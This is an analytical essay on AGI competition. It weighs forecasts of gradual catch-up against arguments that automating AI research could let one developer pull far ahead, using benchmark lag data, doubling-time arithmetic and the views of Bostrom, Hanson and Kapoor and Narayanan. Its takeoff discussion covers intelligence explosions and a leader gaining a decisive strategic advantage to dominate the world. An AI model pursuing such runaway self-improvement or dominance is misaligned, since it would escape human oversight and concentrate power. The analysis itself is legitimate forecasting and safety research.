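# Artificial general intelligence and the limits of forecasts of gradual AI competition

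## What forecasts of gradual competition assume

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. A handful of companies are trying to build it. Many forecasts of how they will compete assume that the companies will stay close in capability, followers will reproduce each advance within months, and prices will fall. These forecasts also assume that if AGI is built, several companies will build it at about the same time.

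Two other positions conflict with this forecast of gradual competition. The first is that general intelligence, or the automation of AI research on the way to it, will break the trend and let whichever company is leading at that moment get far ahead of the rest. The second is that ordinary economic feedback can make a modest lead permanent, even without such a break.

### Terms

People who forecast AGI disagree about what it is. Business Insider's *Here's how far we are from AGI*, a round-up of predictions from 2024, includes two definitions from Richard Socher, who runs an AI search company. Under his economic definition, AGI exists once AI automates 80% of jobs, which he expected within three to five years. Under his wider definition, the system must learn as people do and match some of the most logical people in vision, movement, language and reasoning. The definition affects whether one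 developer can reach AGI before the others. Automating 80% of jobs requires the cooperation of thousands of employers, so no single company could pass that mark on a given day. But one developer can have a system that learns as people do, or one that can do all cognitive work, while its rivals do not.

A frontier developer is a company whose best models are among the most capable in existence. Three American companies clearly qualified in late 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three within a ten-day span that month. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a common measure of capability, combines scores from many benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude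 Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Chinese developers including Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of their systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

A "follower" can therefore be a company that trades first place with a rival from one release to the next, as Anthropic and Google do, or one that trails them both by months, as Moonshot does. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026.

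A follower's distance behind the leader can be measured as a lag or as a capability gap. The lag is the time the follower needs to reach a capability that the leader already has. The capability gap is the difference in capability between the two at one moment. People use "gap" for both. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses it for the lag, which it calculates as the time between a model's release and the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high. In data from June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model of the day, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the lag was 3.4 months and the capability gap was nine points. Nobody could tell from the lag how long GLM-5.2's developer would need to reach 60.

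This makes the lag a late warning of a sudden advance by the leader. If the leader makes an enormous advance tomorrow, the follower's next release will still match some model from before the advance, and the recipe will return three or four months, as usual. The measured lag will begin to grow only later, as successive releases fall short of the new level. The capability gap will widen at once if the leader releases the new model.

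On the research institute Epoch AI's capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points since January 2026. The lag also varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance far above what past progress predicted, and measures its size by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. In one series of chess-program ratings, for example, a jump in 2007 equalled a little over five years of progress at the earlier rate. This measure depends on a judgement about how to extend the old trend.

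Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A sharp takeoff lasts days to months, while a gradual one lasts years or more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for comparing the length of the takeoff with the size of the leader's lead, measured in time. A takeoff can be sharp without any discontinuity. AI Impacts explains that in a feedback loop where AI helps to improve AI, each step comes only a little faster than the last. Strictly, no step is a jump, but if progress becomes fast enough soon enough, the whole process looks like a jump from outside.

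People worry most about the version of that loop that runs through software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on a software intelligence explosion, in which progress comes from better algorithms, code and training data while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. A developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

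### A typical forecast

*Is AI Really Eating the World?*, an essay by Dubach updated in May 2026, is a good example of the gradual forecast. Dubach doubts that AGI will arrive by 2028, but considers who would profit if it did. He argues that AGI would probably reach several companies at roughly the same time, because several already have competing frontier models and capabilities spread quickly among them. These companies would compete on price, and since one more use of a model costs its owner almost nothing, the price would fall toward that cost. The gains would then go to the users, such as engineering firms with better materials and drug companies with better drugs. A company keeps the value for itself only if it has a monopoly, a distinctive product or control of something scarce, and in Dubach's view the seller of a near-commodity model has none of these.

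Dubach's evidence for the fast spread is GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023 with a substantial lead. Within six months Anthropic's Claude 2 was comparable, and within a year several models were at about the same level. He also raises the objection that one company might reach "escape velocity" and get to AGI far enough ahead to establish dominance before the others catch up. He answers "Maybe" and observes that leads have so far lasted months rather than years.

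That answer is a fair account of the past, but it may not apply to AGI, because people did nearly all of the research throughout the GPT-4 episode.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an investor version of the forecast. The success of open models has led investors to fear that if these models stay capable enough at a fraction of the cost, models will become a commodity and frontier developers' margins will collapse. Cloutier and colleagues consider two open models of mid-2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, which they put at more than $65 billion a year. This price pressure doesn't depend on AGI, but it does require open models to stay close behind the frontier.

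The releases of November 2026 largely fit the forecast. TecAdmin lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two companies from the same month, rated them equal on capability, with a model score of 174 each. But PYMNTS noted that Meta was selling a small model for simple, repetitive tasks at $0.10 per million tokens of input. The flagships' input price is eighty times that, and buyers who pay so much more for a better model are not yet buying a commodity. List prices alone also cannot show how close those prices are to the sellers' costs.

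### The four assumptions

The forecast rests on four separate claims:

- The frontier advances at a steady rate.
- Followers keep their lag or shorten it.
- Released models show where the frontier is.
- A lead of a few months decides nothing.

Forecasters seldom state that they assume a steady rate of progress, because the assumption is built into their method. Dubach infers how AGI will spread from how GPT-4 spread, which is sound only if the leader keeps advancing at roughly its past speed. Some insiders do see past progress as regular. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying exponential had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. The assumption would fail if one developer found a method worth several years of ordinary progress and its rivals did not have it. It would also fail if progress accelerated smoothly.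 Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. They also list factors that work against this loop, including diminishing returns, scarce computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation and training runs that take months. A slowdown would break the assumption too, but it would favor the forecast of gradual competition.

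The claim about followers depends on how they follow. They do their own research on chips they buy or rent, and they may also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Tom's Hardware describes pressure on both channels in late 2026. The United States had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed its releases because it lacked advanced chips. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and American developers were hiding more of their models' reasoning, which leaves less to learn from. (Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation.) According to the article, the lag could grow from three to six months to nine, but it does not explain the nine-month figure. It also cites, as a general gap in intelligence, an Epoch AI figure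 of six to seven months that seems to be Barry's, which covers only cyber capabilities. I would not rely on the nine-month estimate, but both channels exist, and governments and leading companies can deliberately restrict them.

Forecasters can only score models they can access, so the forecast has to treat released models as the frontier. But developers withhold some of their best systems or restrict who can use them. Chan and colleagues point out that companies first use the systems that matter for automated research internally, and that much automation could happen there without outsiders seeing it. Parekh writes that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their own unreleased models can do. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS. Epoch AI's table of models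 lists a Google DeepMind mathematics system as "Unreleased" and gives no score for it.

A restricted model is not always more capable than the public one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, has fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5.2 but is the same underlying model. The assumption would fail if the delay between finishing a system and releasing it grew. If the leader keeps a finished model in-house for three months and the follower releases its own immediately, a four-month lag between releases means a seven-month lag between systems.

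Benchmarks can also mislead. Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring all models on one fixed set of them, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. The 18 points between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro and the nine points in June don't show that the gap has doubled, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in the meantime and the Chinese models did badly on some of the tests it added.

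The remaining claim is that a lead of a few months decides nothing. Dubach treats this as nearly a matter of arithmetic, since a company that is alone at the top for four months can charge high prices for four months. People concerned with national power see it differently. Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down to be cautious only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and found nobody with a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was the further ahead, the better. She thinks that anxiety drives much of this, and that many of the claims about China's advantages are ill-informed.

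A short lead would matter if the leader could do a great deal with it before others caught up. Chan and colleagues observe that checks on power between states, between companies or within a government work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. They allow that these checks could survive if capabilities spread to others. AI Impacts "arguably" ties the extreme outcome, a decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world), to a large discontinuity in progress. Even with perfectly steady progress, a short lead could matter if the leader used those few months to lock in customers, capital and chips that followers could never win back.

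### What a four-month lag amounts to

The steady rate carries more of the forecast than the other three claims do, and a small calculation makes this visible. Chan and colleagues measure progress in doublings of software quality, and take 4.5 months as the present doubling time, from estimates of how fast software alone improves the efficiency of AI training. Their calculation has one developer in it. Add a follower that is always four months behind. It stands where the leader stood four months ago, so the gap between them is whatever the leader has gained since:

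gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 1.9

The leader's software is about 1.9 times as good as the follower's, and if progress stays steady, it will still be 1.9 times as good in five years. Even a nine-month lag would only widen the gap to fourfold, where it would stay.

Now let each doubling take 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues derive that ratio from estimates of past returns to research effort, for a world in which AI does all AI research and neither computing power nor data gets in the way. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. The time for n doublings is

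4.5 × (1 − 0.76^n) ÷ (1 − 0.76) months,

which comes to 17.2 months for nine. At that moment the follower stands where the leader stood at 13.2 months, when the leader had completed about 4.4 doublings. The leader is therefore 4.6 doublings ahead, and 2^4.6 is about 24. The lag is four months, as it was at the start, and the gap has gone from 1.9-fold to 24-fold. At the old pace those 4.6 doublings would have taken the leader about 21 months.

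If progress slows instead, so that each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, the same lag matters less. The ninth doubling finishes after 94 months, nearly eight years, and the gap is then 1.14-fold.

| Each doubling takes | Time for nine doublings | Gap at the ninth doubling | Gap after 17.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| as long as the last | 40.5 months | 1.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 76% as long as the last | 17.2 months | 24-fold | 24-fold |
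| 1.2 times as long as the last | 94 months | 1.14-fold | 1.5-fold |

The accelerating case favors the follower by assuming that it stays four months behind throughout, and so reproduces the leader's acceleration four months later. The gradual forecast assumes no more than this. Halving the lag to two months would still leave an eightfold gap at the leader's ninth doubling. To hold the gap at 1.9-fold, the follower would have to be about 13 days behind by then.

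If the gains only reduce the computing power needed to run a system, a 24-fold gap in software quality means that the leader can run 24 times as many automated researchers of a given ability on the same chips. If the gains are in ability, it is much less clear what the gap means, though it does not mean that the leader's system is 24 times as clever. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how a single measure should weigh efficiency against ability.

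The figure of 24 is also only an illustration, because the accelerating case is extremely sensitive near its end. The doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to at most 18.75 months, at which point the equations give infinite progress. With m months left before that limit, the gap for a four-month lag is ((m + 4) ÷ m)^2.53. The gap is 3.2-fold after a year, about 106-fold after 18 months, and about 1,300-fold after 18.5 months. Small changes in the ratio matter just as much. At 80% instead of 76%, the gap after 17.2 months is under sixfold; at 72%, the model has already passed its limit by then. Chan and colleagues note that real research cannot follow the curve to its end, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. How far research could follow the curve is an empirical question, but it is a matter of arithmetic that a constant lag produces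 a growing gap when doubling times get shorter and a shrinking gap when they get longer.

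## The case that competition stays gradual

Since early 2024, no AI model has held the lead for as long as four months, and competitors have usually matched each advance in less than a year. People who expect competition to stay gradual rely on this record, and they also argue that AGI should not change the pattern.

### Who has led since GPT-4

The longest consistent record of which AI models have led comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score of a model at each level of the index. Harder benchmarks still separate new models once they all score near 100% on an easy one, so the index can compare models released years apart. Epoch sets the units arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and places all other models relative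 to those two.

Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI used the index to measure how long each record-setting model held the lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models took the lead between that date and June 2026, and their median stay was about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* gives two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since.

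The Decoder also wrote that the lead had "changed hands" 17 times, which is easy to misread. Lee counted models, so OpenAI ended one lead and began another whenever it improved on its own best system. A later list of record-setting models from Epoch AI includes developers and release dates, which makes it possible to count by company:

| Company in the lead | From | Until | Days | Record-setting models |
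|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 40 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | 72 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 84 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 | 2 |
| Google | 31 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 216 | 4 |
| Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 9 Jun 2026 | 180 | 4 |

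Anthropic then retook the lead with Claude Fable 5. The lead passed from one company to another nine times, but OpenAI held it on 668 of the 831 days in the table, or about 80%. The lead was therefore much more stable than "seven weeks" suggests. Some of the changes were also slight, and Lee did not test them for statistical significance. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year at the top with a lead of only 0.3 points, when the 90% confidence interval for each model was more than six points wide.

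Still, OpenAI's long stretches in first place did not give it a lead that rivals couldn't overcome. In late April 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, and the best model from any other company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 155.9. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic was roughly five months of progress behind, but it was in first place seven weeks later.

The gradualists' best single piece of evidence is probably the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI introduced them in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. When the full o1 came out in December 2024, it scored 7.5 points above the best model from any other company, a lead of more than a year at the older rate. If new methods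 gave their inventors lasting leads, this one should have. But about four months after OpenAI released its September models, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scored above both of them, and Google passed o1 at the end of March 2025.

OpenAI sold access to o1-preview from the start, so every rival knew that the approach behind it worked and could have its own researchers try to reproduce it. A developer that kept such a method secret would give rivals much less information.

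### How far behind the followers are

The four-month estimate of the open-weight lag given earlier comes from Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, and it depends on a generous definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

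The size of the capability gap also suggests a lag of more than four months. Edwards and Emberson found a gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), which the frontier takes about seven months to rise at 14 points a year. They add that this may be an underestimate, partly because of withheld models and partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

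An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. The increase from three months to four might be the start of a trend, but the newer window covers only five months and contains few leading open models. The lag also varies by task. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

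Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. The longest lag, 14 months, came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. To measure the lag, Epoch took the best Chinese model on each day and counted back to the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal.

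The same method, applied to Epoch's newer list of scores, shows how much the answer depends on the day. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6. American developers had moved more than a point beyond that level on 11 December 2025, so the lag was 7.1 months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day at 157.3, which took the lag down to 4.4 months overnight. A lag measured this way climbs by a day every day until the follower's next good release and then drops. (K3's own 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the drop could also have been much smaller or larger.)

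Analysts who want a steadier number can fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing, but notes that smooth lines hide breaks in the trend. That drawback is serious here because the dispute is about such a break.

Other reports have the United States and China almost level. In April 2026 The Next Web (2026) described the gap as having "collapsed to 2.7%", citing Stanford University's AI Index. That percentage comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference by the lower rating gives 2.7%, but the starting point of such a scale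 is arbitrary. Add 1,000 points to every model and the "gap" falls to 1.6%, though no one's preferences have changed. On the usual formula for ratings of this kind, the difference means that people prefer the American model's answer in

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

of comparisons. So the two models were close in what people liked, on whatever questions they happened to ask.

In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a similar figure from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence. Lea put the gap on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles, at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. A percentage difference in scores is bound to look small when both models get most of the marks, and DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's. Only three of the top 15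 models on LiveBench were Chinese, and Lea cautioned that such rankings shift. The following month, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which had changed its tests.

Qian attributes part of the talk that China is catching up to lingering shock over DeepSeek's R1, since evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind. A lag of four to seven months fits the evidence better than near-parity. It also fits the gradual forecast, which requires only that followers keep reaching the level the leaders reached earlier.

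### AGI without a finish line

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, think the idea of a race to AGI is mistaken because there is no finish line. They wrote *AGI is not a milestone* for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, after OpenAI released the o3 model in April 2025. They write that AGI "does not represent a discontinuity in the properties or impacts of AI systems". They think businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI.

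Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a real milestone because an explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and because it immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have neither a clear moment of success nor such immediate effects.

They argue that nobody would be able to tell when AGI had arrived, because every way of defining it fails. Definitions based on effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, depend on what people allow a system to do. However able a system is, it can't replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run experiments on patients. Definitions based on what goes on inside the system fail because researchers have no good way to observe that. Definitions based on test results encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests. A more capable version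 of o3 could be superhuman at chess by downloading a chess program. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real jobs.

They expect no immediate impact either, since adoption (which they call diffusion) took decades for electricity, computing and the internet.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect capabilities to spread too fast for any rival to keep a lead. Hundreds of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and most of them work for private companies, which can't keep secrets on that scale. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to 12 months behind, and they expected countries to stay roughly level. They don't think a few months' advantage would be critical, because they believe a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on access that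 people can grant or withhold.

Much of this is persuasive about the economy as a whole but weaker about a race between developers. Slow adoption protects followers only if the leader has to wait for other people to adopt its system. In AI research, the leader can use its new system to develop the next one without persuading a hospital, a regulator or an outside employer. The point about power has a similar gap, because the company that owns the leading system decides what access the system gets, and a company that wanted to exploit its lead would grant a lot. The difficulty of defining AGI doesn't help the followers either, because if nobody can see a threshold, rivals may not notice that the leader has crossed it.

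Kapoor and Narayanan observe that AI already does a significant share of AI research and that other bottlenecks remain, including the cost of computing, the slow collection of real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas while neglecting better ones. But they acknowledge, "We could be wrong about this." They write that AI might improve itself without any clear limit, which could bring some sudden effects even if widespread adoption stayed slow. They want early warning systems for such self-improvement, and they note that AGI could arrive long before or long after it.

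The concession matters a great deal for competition, because a reader can accept everything they write about AGI as a label and still expect one developer to pull further ahead of the others if automated research turns out to speed up further research.

### Many small improvements

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has defended gradual competition on different grounds since 2008, when he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might improve its own AI so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson replied that innovation rarely works like that, because most progress is the sum of many small improvements that different people find and that spread through copying, trade and hiring. Any one team contributes a small part of the total and gets the rest from outside, he argued, so a team that cut itself off would soon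 fall behind, however clever it was.

A simple model makes clear why the size of the improvements matters. Suppose two equally good developers each find N improvements a year on average, all of the same size, at random times and without sharing any. After a year, chance alone will have put one of them ahead. The typical size of that lead (one standard deviation), measured in years of progress, is

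√(2 ÷ N).

With 100 small improvements a year, the lead from luck comes to about seven weeks. With four large ones, it is about eight and a half months. Sharing makes both leads smaller. So if Hanson is right about the size of improvements, luck can't put a developer very far ahead of an equally good rival.

Hanson could be wrong if a single very large improvement exists, and learning from experience may be one. Current models don't acquire lasting skills as they work, which Kapoor and Narayanan call an open research problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which models repeatedly play the same complicated board game, and found little evidence that they learn from their mistakes. The first developer to solve this problem might have an advance that no collection of small improvements could match. Hanson could answer that reasoning models were also a large improvement,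 and rivals had their own within months.

The model's other weak point is its assumption that improvements arrive independently. If each discovery makes the next one come sooner, the developer that is ahead also finds its next improvement sooner, and the leads no longer average out. This effect is modest with human researchers, because a company has the same people after a breakthrough as before it, but a company whose researchers are AI systems can upgrade all of them at once.

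Hanson's argument also depends on sharing, which developers can restrict. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer employees will know the full method and be able to take it to a rival.

### Investors, suppliers and customers

A frontier AI developer depends heavily on outsiders. It raises money from investors, rents or buys computing power from partners with their own interests, and waits for chips that other companies make. These outsiders can ask questions, impose conditions and refuse to pay for the next expansion. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, Microsoft's support helped him return within days, which suggests that an outside partner can have more power than the board. Stories of a runaway leader usually concentrate instead on what happens inside one company. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 and the best-known example, the leading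 developer automates research and pulls ahead, and hardly anyone except the US government is in a position to stop it.

Serving customers also slows the leader, because a developer has to sell its models to pay for research, and the chips that serve customers are not available for experiments. The revenue forecast that went with *AI 2027* had the leading company charging $2,000 a month for an automated office worker, $10,000 for a software engineer and $20,000 for a researcher. Those prices seem unlikely to last with rivals less than a year behind. Lower prices mean less revenue, a smaller research budget and slower progress. Turning general intelligence into something a particular business can use also takes many other companies, which would share in the profits.

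Part of this argument, the doubt that revenue would grow quickly, has held up poorly. The *AI 2027* forecast of $100 billion a year by mid-2027 seemed unlikely, but by August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was already about two-thirds of that, based on the figure from Cloutier and colleagues. Customers did constrain the company, but their spending also funded its expansion.

Investors and suppliers can also widen a lead, because they want to back the winner. A developer that moves clearly ahead may find capital and chips easier to get, while its rivals find them harder. Google designs its own chips, owns its own data centres and has other profitable businesses, so partners have less leverage over it than over OpenAI or Anthropic. Pressure from investors, suppliers and partners also takes effect through contracts and construction, and a software intelligence explosion would not have to wait for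 either. If it took only a few months, the leader could divert computing power from customers to research, accept the lost revenue and finish before its next funding round. Outsiders can restrain a leader that needs something from them soon, so their influence is strongest in the slow scenarios that gradualists already expect.

### Intelligence as a society

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in *Science* in March 2026 that advanced intelligence will be plural and social rather than one enormous mind. Human beings became capable by dividing up work, arguing, checking each other and building institutions, and on this view AI will develop in a similar way, as a large mixed society of people and AI systems. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask which company will build *the* AGI, because capability would be spread across many participants and no developer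 could own all of them.

Advanced AI may well work this way, but a single company could own the whole society of minds. A developer can run many copies of its own models, give them different roles and have them criticise each other's work. It would then have the plural intelligence that Evans and his colleagues describe, without sharing it with competitors. The argument counts against a runaway leader only if the variety has to come from outside the company, for example from scientists with their own laboratories or firms with knowledge they have never written down. Medicine and manufacturing plausibly need such outsiders. AI research needs them less, because a developer can write the code, run the experiments and read the results itself.

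### A record from before automated research

The historical record is still the strongest part of the gradualist case, but it is short. The index covers about three and a quarter years up to June 2026, and it opens with GPT-4, the one model that did lead for a long time. If large breaks happen at random, once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in that period is e^(−0.325), or about 72%. If they happen every two years on average, the chance is about 20%. The record is therefore some evidence against frequent breaks but almost none against rare ones, and people who worry about AGI are concerned with an event that may happen only once.

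A longer record would not fully answer the objection either. Throughout these years, every leading company relied on human researchers, who think at about the same speed everywhere, read the same papers and change jobs. A follower with enough talent and computing power could therefore work about as fast as the leader. Once AI systems do most of the research, the record will come from conditions that no longer hold, because being ahead may itself give the leader more and better researchers than the follower has.

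Gradualists can fairly reply that the automation of AI research began before 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan observed in 2025 that AI was already doing a significant part of this research. If that were enough to set off a feedback loop, progress at the frontier should have been accelerating, but it wasn't, at least on Epoch's index. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the top score rose 13.4 points in just under 11 months. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose 12.5 points in ten months. Both rates are just under 15 points a year.

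That is evidence against an acceleration already under way in public models by mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about full automation, because people's speed limits the whole process as long as they have to do some essential part of the work.

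## The case that general intelligence would break the trend

People who expect general intelligence to break the trend argue that the first developer to fully automate AI research could complete a takeoff before its rivals have properly begun one.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

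He did not say how long each round of design would take, and most of the later debate is about that question. If each generation of machines needed ten years to design the next, rivals would have plenty of time to copy it.

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a short transition from human-like AI to something unimaginably more capable. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. He expected more computing power to drive part of the transition and the AI's own new abilities to drive the rest.

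Yudkowsky later illustrated his distrust of trends with Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every eighteen months. If minds running a million times as fast as ours took over chip research, they would do eighteen months of thinking in 47 seconds, so it would be odd to expect the next doubling to take another eighteen months. It would still take longer than 47 seconds, because factories and experiments wouldn't speed up with the thinking, and Alexander grants that such inputs would dominate. The example is a good reason to doubt that an old rate of progress will continue after a change in who does the work, but it gives no estimate of the new rate.

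### Bostrom's comparison of lead and takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the argument into one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of progress is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so if effort grows tenfold while recalcitrance grows fivefold, progress doubles in speed. Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, that this equation is true by definition. The argument therefore depends entirely on how the two quantities behave near human level.

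Bostrom expects effort to rise because a system that reaches human level will attract money and staff and, as it improves, will do more of the work itself. At what he calls the crossover, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain, so progress can accelerate even if recalcitrance stays the same. He also thinks recalcitrance could fall around human level. He concludes that a takeoff is more likely to last minutes to years than decades, though he doesn't rule out decades.

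Grace broke this reasoning into ten steps and found the approach to crossover the most controversial. She observed that optimization power rises in all sorts of projects that don't end up producing most of their own inputs. For example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time. Its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a gain to cause an explosion. This objection was strong in 2014, but it is weaker against a company whose main product writes code and runs experiments, because that product can speed up far more of the company's work.

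Bostrom compares a project's lead over its nearest follower with the length of the takeoff. If the lead is longer, the leader finishes its takeoff before the follower starts. Leads between the superpowers ranged from one to 60 months in the six strategic Cold War technologies he examined, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher.

A lead shorter than the takeoff may still be enough. Bostrom imagines a takeoff of one year in which the system needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence, a level far above the combined ability of present-day humanity. He gives the leader a six-month lead. With the four-month lag typical of recent years, and the crossover always three-quarters of the way through, the comparison comes out like this:

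| Takeoff lasts | Follower's position when the leader finishes | Distance from the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Three months from starting | Almost four months short of it |
| One year | Eight months in | One month short of it |
| Ten years | Nine years and eight months in | Two years and two months past it |

In a one-month takeoff the leader is alone, while in a ten-year takeoff the follower is nearly level with it. The one-year case is harder to judge. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the follower is eight months into its own takeoff and still relies mostly on human effort. That result depends on placing the crossover at nine months. If it came at seven, the follower would already be a month past it, and nobody knows the shape of the curve well enough to choose between the two. The table also gives the follower a constant lag, so it leaves out copying, which would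 shorten the lag, and sabotage by the leader, which would lengthen it.

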